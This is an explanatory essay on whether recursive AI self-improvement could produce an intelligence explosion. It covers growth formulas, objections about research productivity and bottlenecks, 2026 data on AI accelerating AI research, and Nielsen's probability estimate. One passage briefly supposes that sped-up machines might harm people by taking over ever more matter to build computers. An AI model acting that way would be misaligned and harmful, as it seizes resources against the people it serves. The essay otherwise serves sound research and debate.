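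These figures count generations, so at one generation a year even the runaway chain would take half a century to reach 100. To make the growth fast, Chalmers combines it with Solomonoff's speed-up, in which each machine is also twice as fast as its designer and infinitely many generations fit into four years. By generation 49 the machines would be running more than 500 trillion times as fast as at the start. He accepts that the laws of physics would eventually end this process, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit.

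In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the gains as a question about returns on investment. A machine that invests thought in improving itself gains a greater ability to think, which it can invest again. He returns to his example of the first nuclear reactor. Physicists describe a chain reaction by a factor k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. In Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were delayed, and with the same k and no delay it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

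Fermi could calculate in advance when the reaction would start to sustain itself, because he understood uranium. Nobody can do the same for an AI, but the comparison is still useful for sorting opinions. In the chains above, k corresponds to the amount added in one generation divided by the amount added in the generation before, which is 1.1 in the runaway chain and about 0.5 in the one that levels off. Yudkowsky describes three positions:

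- If k is less than 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so the return on an amount of work w might be only log(w). With 1,000 units of work, the return is 6.908. Adding that return to the original work raises it to 6.915, and doing so again changes it by less than a hundred-thousandth.
- If k is just above 1, there is "intelligence combustion". The world economy already consists of intelligent beings who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI would speed this up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubled in somewhere between a month and a year. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
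- If k is well above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent.

His evidence for the last position comes from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds do not seem to have become exponentially harder to find. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also covers only natural selection up to the human level, while the dispute is about engineering beyond that level. He proposes that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve, so that people can use the historical record to rule out some of the curves.

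### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's formula is a curve of this kind. It makes the rate of change of intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's level of intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it is rising. O, the optimization power, is the quality-adjusted design effort that people and machines put into improving the system. R, the recalcitrance, is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If the effort is 10 units a month and each unit of intelligence takes 5, intelligence rises by 2 units a month.

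We can't predict anything from the formula until we specify how O and R change as I rises. The table shows three possibilities, each starting from I = 1. Here a and r are constants, and k now means a divided by r.

| Effort (O) | Recalcitrance (R) | Rate of change (dI/dt) | Intelligence at time t | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | r | k | 1 + kt | Linear |
| a × I | r | k × I | e^(kt) | Exponential |
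| a × I | r / I | k × I² | 1 / (1 − kt) | Hyperbolic |

In the linear case, the same people keep working on a problem that never gets harder or easier, so progress is steady. In the exponential case, the system does the design work itself, and a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort. In the hyperbolic case, it supplies twice the effort and each unit of improvement also takes half as much effort, so it improves four times as fast. When k is 0.1 a month, intelligence after nine months is 1.9 in the linear case, about 2.5 in the exponential case and 10 in the hyperbolic case, where the formula reaches infinity a month later.

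Bostrom's own figures come from a slightly more detailed version, in which people go on working alongside the machine:

dI/dt = c × I × (1 + I)

The 1 in the brackets is the people's effort, which stays constant, and the I beside it is the machine's effort. The calculation starts at I = 1, when the machine contributes as much as the people do. The I outside the brackets comes from dividing by recalcitrance, which is 1/I. The constant c sets the pace of growth. Before the machine contributes anything, the equation is dI/dt = c × I. Bostrom assumes that capacity doubles every 18 months during this period, so c is ln 2 / 18, or about 0.039 a month.

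The solution is

I / (1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

with t in months. The left side gets closer and closer to 1 as intelligence rises but would equal 1 only if intelligence were infinite. The right side equals 1 at exactly 18 months. For the first doubling, the left side must be 2/3, which happens after about 7.5 months. The next doublings take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and intelligence has grown a thousandfold just before the end.

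Almost all of this speed comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. With everything else unchanged, the thousandfold increase takes about thirteen and a half years if recalcitrance stays constant, and more than 2,000 years if it rises in proportion to intelligence.

### How well the evidence supports the growth assumptions

Chalmers offers very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He expects that a 10 percent gain in ability would lead to all sorts of breakthroughs. As an example, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

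Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries still remained. The thesis has to hold through dozens of rounds of improvement, not just at the start of a field, when nobody denies that returns can be high. He adds that the example shifts from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout does not fix the example, because Turing's machines could not design anything, and his achievement suggests that he was much better at design than the average person.

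These objections succeed against the example, but they do not show that the thesis is false. Chalmers conceded in 2012 that he had no decisive argument for the thesis, and said that his case might depend largely on it. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it. He also reported a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences had suggested. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at training teachers, would train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, probably because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because brains have limits. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot establish the conclusion. Advocates need a reason to think that designing AI is different from training teachers.

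Bostrom supported his assumption that recalcitrance falls by citing improvements in software and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If capacity doubles every 18 months while people apply constant effort, each doubling takes the same effort but adds twice as much capacity as the one before. The effort needed to add one unit therefore halves with each doubling, which is what R = 1/I means.

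Thorstad replies that Bostrom misreads the history in two ways. First, the effort increased rather than staying constant. Economists have found that keeping up Moore's law took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Second, intelligence rose more slowly than hardware capacity. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. On measures such as chess ratings, exponential growth in computing power has brought linear gains at best. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

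The point about effort weakens the argument less than he suggests. The research effort needed for a doubling rose eighteenfold, but R in the formula is the effort needed to add one unit. With a doubling every two years, chips had about three million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971, so a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. The research effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. That is close to R = 1/I^0.8, which is a little less steep than Bostrom assumed but still gives hyperbolic growth if effort rises in proportion to I.

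His point about intelligence is much stronger. If each doubling of transistors adds a fixed amount of intelligence, as the chess ratings suggest, then the effort needed to add a unit of intelligence rose eighteenfold over the same history. The history of chip-making can therefore support either falling or rising recalcitrance, depending on whether I stands for transistors or for something more like a chess rating.

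Bostrom also described ways in which recalcitrance might be low for a while. Once engineers had simulated one brain, they could quickly simplify the simulation. An AI might absorb the whole Library of Congress, or move to far more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think they would carry a system all the way to superintelligence. He thinks Bostrom's other suggestions, that one clever insight or a shift to more general reasoning might be enough, restate the hypothesis. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, similarly judged the chapter's case for a faster transition weak, because stocks of unused hardware and unread text can each be used only once. That leaves a very large increase in effort as the main reason to expect an explosion.

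### Whether intelligence is a quantity that can explode

Pigliucci complained that Chalmers never defined human-level or greater-than-human AI in his talk, and that nobody could tell one from the other without a way to measure intelligence. Chalmers does define the levels in the published paper, but by comparisons such as the one with a mouse. These give a sense of the distance between levels, but they can't be used to measure a 10 percent gain.

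Hutter (2012) shows in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the choice of scale can create or remove an explosion. Hutter, an AI researcher who agrees with most of what Chalmers wrote, imagines a world that consists only of chess. A perfect strategy exists, so intelligence (I) in that world has a maximum, which he sets at 1. If a program's intelligence rises steadily and reaches 1 at time 1, there is no explosion on this scale. If the same program is measured by 1/(1 − I) instead, its score is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and it becomes infinite at time 1, although the program plays exactly the same moves. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible here. Chalmers makes the reverse point, that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match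 what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Hutter had helped develop a formal measure for the real world too. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and it averages an agent's performance over all of them, with more weight on the simpler ones. Scores run from 0 to 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. Taken at face value, the measure rules out an explosion because scores have an upper limit. Hutter doubts that people are already near the maximum but cannot exclude it. The limit on scores does not limit the danger, because he warns that a tiny difference in score might decide which agent survives, just as a split second decides a race.

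Other definitions lead to different answers. Thorstad mentions a 2019 definition by the AI researcher François Chollet, which equates intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. On that definition, a system that improves at a task only through more practice is not more intelligent. Much of what looks like rapid growth in intelligence might then be growth in experience. The definition also applies to a chosen range of tasks, so a system could improve greatly on one range and hardly at all on another.

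Chalmers answers these objections without using the word "intelligence". His argument needs some ability, which he calls G, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of G. It also needs an ability that people care about, H, which increases when G increases enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If each programmer can write a program that is a proportionately better programmer, G will grow explosively and H will increase too. Pigliucci had dismissed G in the talk as an unspecified quantity, but these examples make it specific enough to test.

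This answer seems to meet the objection about definitions, but it requires a second assumption. An explosion in programming ability is dangerous only if it also brings other abilities, such as skill in science, persuasion or war. Chalmers accepts that abilities which go together in humans might not go together in machines. He thinks enough of them would to make any explosion interesting, but he leaves open how closely they would be linked.

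### The objection from computational complexity

The computer scientist Drew McDermott tried to show mathematically that the argument fails. One of his objections was that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit, as in the chain of halving gains. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because they require every generation to improve on the last by at least a fixed minimum. This is logically correct, but a definition cannot guarantee that such improvements will be available, so the objection is still a reason to doubt the proportionality thesis.

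The other objection, made by McDermott (2012) in *Theorem (informal statement)*, is that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Whether a school's lessons can fit into a timetable without clashes is an NP problem. A finished timetable is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can become hopelessly slow as the school grows. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are, and McDermott is right, no method of improving AI can be extended in the way he thinks the argument requires.

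Chalmers replied that extendible methods appear only in his second premise, the step from human-level AI to something slightly better, for which a small extension is enough. He expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods for the later steps, so no single method has to work indefinitely.

In their 2012 chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that McDermott had formalized the wrong idea. His version requires the program produced at each step to solve every problem in a certain class in polynomial time, the moderate growth in running time that defines P. An intelligence explosion does not need that, because an AI could become a much better designer without ever solving the worst cases. Similarly, a delivery company benefits from software that finds shorter routes for its own vans, even if no software can quickly find the best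 route on every possible map.

The replies refute the claim of impossibility, but the hardness of these problems may still matter. If the problems in designing AI usually require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, the result is Yudkowsky's fizzle. Whether they usually do is a question about AI research that theorems about worst cases cannot settle.

### Faster and more numerous machines

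Chalmers argues that even if the proportionality thesis fails and machines could not become much cleverer than people, they could still become much faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. That would be like hundreds of people thinking roughly 160 million times faster than normal. He thinks such a being would be very close to superintelligence.

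*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists several objections, including one by the AI researcher Toby Walsh to treating speed as intelligence. He argues that however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess. This is a good objection to the idea that faster hardware is enough for superintelligence. It has much less force against the fallback, which starts with machines that can already do human-level research, because a competent researcher, unlike the dog, usually gains a good deal from extra time.

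Hutter argues that if a simulated world and everyone in it sped up together, the inhabitants would notice no change, while people outside would eventually see only activity they could not follow. Speed would explode, but possibly nobody would experience an explosion of intelligence. People outside could still be harmed, for instance if the machines took over more and more matter to build computers.

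*Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought and a co-author, similarly retreats to a weaker claim. It answers recent philosophical critics by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. It also defends strong growth with evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model.

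When the co-author announced the paper on an online forum, a reader challenged the assumption that twice the computing power gives twice as many effective AI researchers. The reader argued that two copies of a system are not equivalent to two people, because the copies share the same ideas and blind spots. The co-author asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory, and argued that her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring must settle for ever weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory".

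How much this disagreement matters depends on recalcitrance. Suppose effort in Bostrom's formula rises only as I^g, where g = 1 means that doubling the computing power doubles the research, and a smaller g means that extra copies add less. If recalcitrance is constant, any g below 1 makes growth slower than exponential, so there is no explosion if the reader's doubt is correct. If recalcitrance falls as steeply as the cost of transistors did, growth is hyperbolic for any g above about 0.2, so an explosion would occur even if the Avas wasted most of their effort.

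## What could slow or stop the growth

Progress will speed up as machines improve machines only if research effort grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Sceptics have good evidence that problems get harder, and that slow steps and shortages can hold back even very able researchers. For a long time, advocates answered mostly with analogies and thought experiments. Economists have begun to estimate whether AI contributes enough to its own improvement to overcome these obstacles, and in 2026 AI companies published some of the figures needed to check.

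### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface that bite easily are caught first, and the deeper, warier ones take longer to catch. Economists call this falling research productivity, meaning that a fixed amount of research effort yields less and less progress.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence, an eighteenfold rise over four decades in the research effort behind Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling every two years only because the industry kept adding researchers. Research effort doubled about every ten years over that period.

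The decline in research productivity looks worse in drug development. Thorstad cites a 2012 study by Jack Scannell and colleagues showing that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Safety rules became much stricter over that time, so these figures probably exaggerate how much harder the science became. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

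One reply is that these studies set too high a standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the chip study, points out that each doubling starts from a much denser chip, so it is not surprising that later doublings take many more people.

Another reply is that this problem might not affect machines. Thorstad partly agrees, because human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, and machines would be good at that learning. But he argues that the main difficulty is that research problems get harder, whoever works on them. This seems right, but machines that improve quickly enough could still solve more of them every year.

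### The slowest step sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. AI can speed up nine weeks of the work, but not the tenth, which goes to something like waiting for a delivery. If AI does its share ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 weeks, which is about five times as fast. Even if AI does its share instantly, the project still takes a week, so it can never be more than ten times as fast. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to algorithms, which can run no faster than their slowest part allows.

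| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 1,000 times as fast | If AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Each row assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part, which is often too pessimistic. A laboratory short of people to run experiments might plan them better and run fewer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a formula that allows for this. With unlimited computing power, research capacity rises to

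1 / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

times what people could manage alone. Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When α is 90 percent and σ is 0, the limit is ten, as in the table. When σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundred. It stays finite as long as people have to do some of the tasks.

A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which is enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Bottlenecks therefore give much more reason to doubt that machines will surpass humans as far as humans surpass mice than to doubt a few years of very fast change.

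The share of work that only people can do is also shrinking. Many researchers expected that people would still be needed to judge what to try next. Anthropic tested this by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's score as 51 percent in November 2025 and 64 percent the following April.

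### Chips, energy, money and data

Physical limits are easiest to see in hardware. Thorstad notes that transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing them more tightly produces more heat than a chip can safely get rid of, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Most of the forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s or thought it already had.

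Companies can get round this for a while by buying more chips. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure but warns that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for such expansion. An industry that used 1 percent of the world's output and tripled its share every year would need all of it in just over four years. Expansion also faces local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

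Advocates of a fast explosion reply that better software needs no new factories. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700. If AI systems could keep finding such savings, they could improve rapidly on existing computers.

This works only if the savings don't depend on bigger computers, and there is evidence that many do. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or the computing power, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing power, raising the quality of the algorithms from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times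 as capable, but raising it further adds nothing without more computing power.

Some improvements also have a limit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, and filtering the text that a model learns from seems to give a one-time boost. AI might therefore advance in spurts, speeding up while it improves the parts it can and slowing down when the other parts hold it back.

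### When performance rises more slowly than computing power

The remaining obstacle Thorstad raises is that exponential growth in computing power often brings only linear gains in performance, as with chess ratings. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) also found this pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Thorstad argues that if intelligence behaves the same way, it could grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

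The pattern also seems to hold for today's general-purpose AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. Each doubling of the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points, and this has held approximately over a very wide range of computing power.

But this does not rule out an explosion, because some points on an index may add more to research output than others. If each point raised output by a constant percentage, a linear rise in the score would produce an exponential rise in output. Given Thompson's finding, the hypothesis depends on how much each further point helps researchers, and we can't learn that from chess ratings or weather forecasts.

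### How large the returns would have to be

A feedback loop can also fail without reaching any physical limit. The population growth that von Foerster projected to infinity came from a loop in which more people had more ideas, which supported more people. The loop raised the population from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but it weakened as people chose to have fewer children. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

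Cunningham and colleagues analyse AI research as a loop of the same general kind. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. With the number of people and computers fixed, the loop speeds up by itself only if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

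The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort during a period of steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. A doubling of efficiency, like a doubling of computing power, adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which is just enough to offset the next doubling of efficiency taking twice as much work.

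They then estimate the actual gain per point from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, well short of 15 percent. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency would then take about a third longer than the one before, and progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and computers.

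Chip-making had a much higher return on this measure. Chip density doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort, even though each doubling of density needed more people than the last. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, provided that the product does enough of the research. Denser chips contributed little to designing the next ones, so they did not set off an explosion.

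The 15 percent threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold for four published estimates of that rate, using the same formula and assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
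| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough for the loop to speed up by itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would come to about 4 percent a point, which is below every threshold in the table. They also expect each new point to help research more than earlier ones did, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current value. These numbers support at most the conclusion that AI research had probably not become self-accelerating by mid-2026 but could soon.

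Earlier estimates also leave open whether software progress could feed on itself and cause an explosion. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether automated AI research could do this through software alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite the report as evidence that past software progress would not have sustained an acceleration without additional feedback, so AI would have to do much of the research. A 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that returns to research effort could be high enough for an explosion, but its evidence was mixed.

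This all assumes that extra research effort is useful even if the number of computers stays the same. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tested that assumption with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' thinking, and the reverse. An estimate above 1 means that more thinking can largely make up for fewer computers. If it is below 1, the shortage of computers eventually stops progress unless ideas become easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

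The estimate of how easily computing power and researchers' labor can replace each other was 2.58 in one model and about zero in the other. The first model counts total computing power, while the second counts how many experiments close to the size of the largest AI models it can run. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that one can replace the other. But the largest AI models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive. If researchers need experiments of that size, the same data suggest that extra thinking would help very little without more computers.

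Whitfill and Wu do not know which model is correct, and they have only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. In one of their checks, a different way of calculating computing costs lowers the optimistic figure from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below 1, where their own theory predicts that an explosion would stall, yet they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

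### What AI companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports rapid growth in the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from 1 percent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters story. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. AI also collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

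If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went on at its old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, by the bottleneck calculation. Any larger speed-up would have to come from the work that people and AI do together. Some of what Claude leads may be extra work that nobody would have done otherwise, which would make the gain even smaller.

Figures for code are more striking but harder to interpret, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. A post on the blog of Redwood Research,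 an AI safety organization, had offered a guess that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90 percent of the code.

The most direct evidence about progress itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

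METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

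In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from figures in the private version. In that version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

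A doubled pace is serious evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but it does not show that the loop will keep accelerating by itself. A company that suddenly gained thousands of competent assistants would also work faster, and might then settle at the new pace. The 26 percent and 90 percent figures measure AI's contribution to the work, but the hypothesis depends on how much further progress each improvement brings. Code output rose to 45 times its earlier level while the pace of improvement roughly doubled, which suggests that much of the extra code did not speed up improvement, although the two figures use different starting dates.

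To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know how much faster work goes when a company switches to a better model and changes nothing else, but companies increase everything at once. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, according to a July 2026 announcement that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on spending on AI assistance. They ask companies to publish what they spend on it, on people and on experiments, and how quickly their algorithms improve.

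### What the mathematics results of 2026 changed

Some earlier sceptics doubted that machines would ever do original intellectual work at the highest level. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in the 1960s that this meant no machine could equal the human mind, and Penrose later developed a similar argument. Others accepted that machines could calculate and recombine existing knowledge, but expected that only people would come up with new mathematical ideas.

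Results from 2026 have made these doubts outdated as predictions about what machines can do. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026). In October, the company released solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

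Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Decades of work had reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices to about n^2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models found a method in the autumn of 2026 that needs about n^2.25 steps, and then proved that no method can do better. Thorstad had suggested that researchers might already be close to the best possible algorithms after working on them for so long. They were not in this case, but the models needed only about two months to find both the improvement and the limit on further improvement. Methods of this kind often save time only on matrices far larger than anyone uses, so the discovery may not make AI any cheaper to train.

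Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a finished proof, so an AI system can try many approaches and quickly find out which one works. Testing a new way to train a large model, however, may take weeks and many chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is more likely in the near term to accelerate in areas where checking is easy, such as mathematics and software, than in everything at once.

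In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite itself might do so within weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small improvements in different places, which competitors copy or buy. He argued that AI would therefore speed up the economy as a whole, and no single project would leave everyone else behind.

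Neither Hanson's picture nor Yudkowsky's fits 2026 very well. Progress has taken enormous investment and thousands of researchers, and several companies remain close to one another, much as Hanson expected. But the acceleration is happening mainly inside the companies that build AI. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A feedback loop could therefore become very fast inside a few companies before it had much effect on most of the economy, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

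## The argument that a singularity cannot be ruled out

The measurements from 2026 neither establish a self-accelerating loop nor exclude one. Many advocates of caution think this uncertainty is a reason to act. They argue that anyone who confidently denies that a singularity will happen is claiming to know what would stop it, and nobody knows that. They conclude that a reasonable person must give it some probability, and that even a small probability of an event this large is worth acting on.

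The argument is attractive because it assumes little. An advocate can accept most of Thorstad's objections to the growth argument and reply that they make a singularity less likely, not impossible. The last step moves from a small probability to action by multiplying the probability by the stakes. The earlier steps depend on how small the probability can reasonably be, which ignorance alone does not establish.

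### Nielsen's calculation

The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to supply one. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's scenario into three events:

- A: within a hundred years, people build computers that are at least as intelligent as humans.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than people.
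- C: the world changes so much that it becomes unrecognizable.

C is a transformation, which could be good or bad, so the result is not the probability of a disaster. In this story C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does. The probability of C is therefore

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Nielsen did not argue for exact values. He proposed the widest range that he thought a reasonable person could defend for each step, and then a narrower range for moderate people.

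| Probability | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| C (the product) | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

He defended these limits by pointing to overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100 percent certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. He would have found it hard to take seriously anyone who put A at 0.01, because that would require a deep insight into how human thought compares with computing, and even the leading experts did not understand the brain or machine intelligence well. He thought 0.99 was just as bad, because engineers might run into some unknown physical effect, and there is at least a few percent chance that civilization will suffer a major setback within a century.

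On this account, even the most sceptical reasonable person would put the chance of a singularity at one in 500. Nielsen thought this was close to a serious possibility, and that anyone who put the chance that low would have to defend an extreme set of positions.

Fifteen years later, the lower limit for A looks far too low, because AI systems now do part of AI research. Raising A to 0.9 while keeping the other two steps at their minimum gives 1.8 percent, nine times Nielsen's lowest figure. The warning against overconfidence could not have justified this increase, which depends on evidence about machines.

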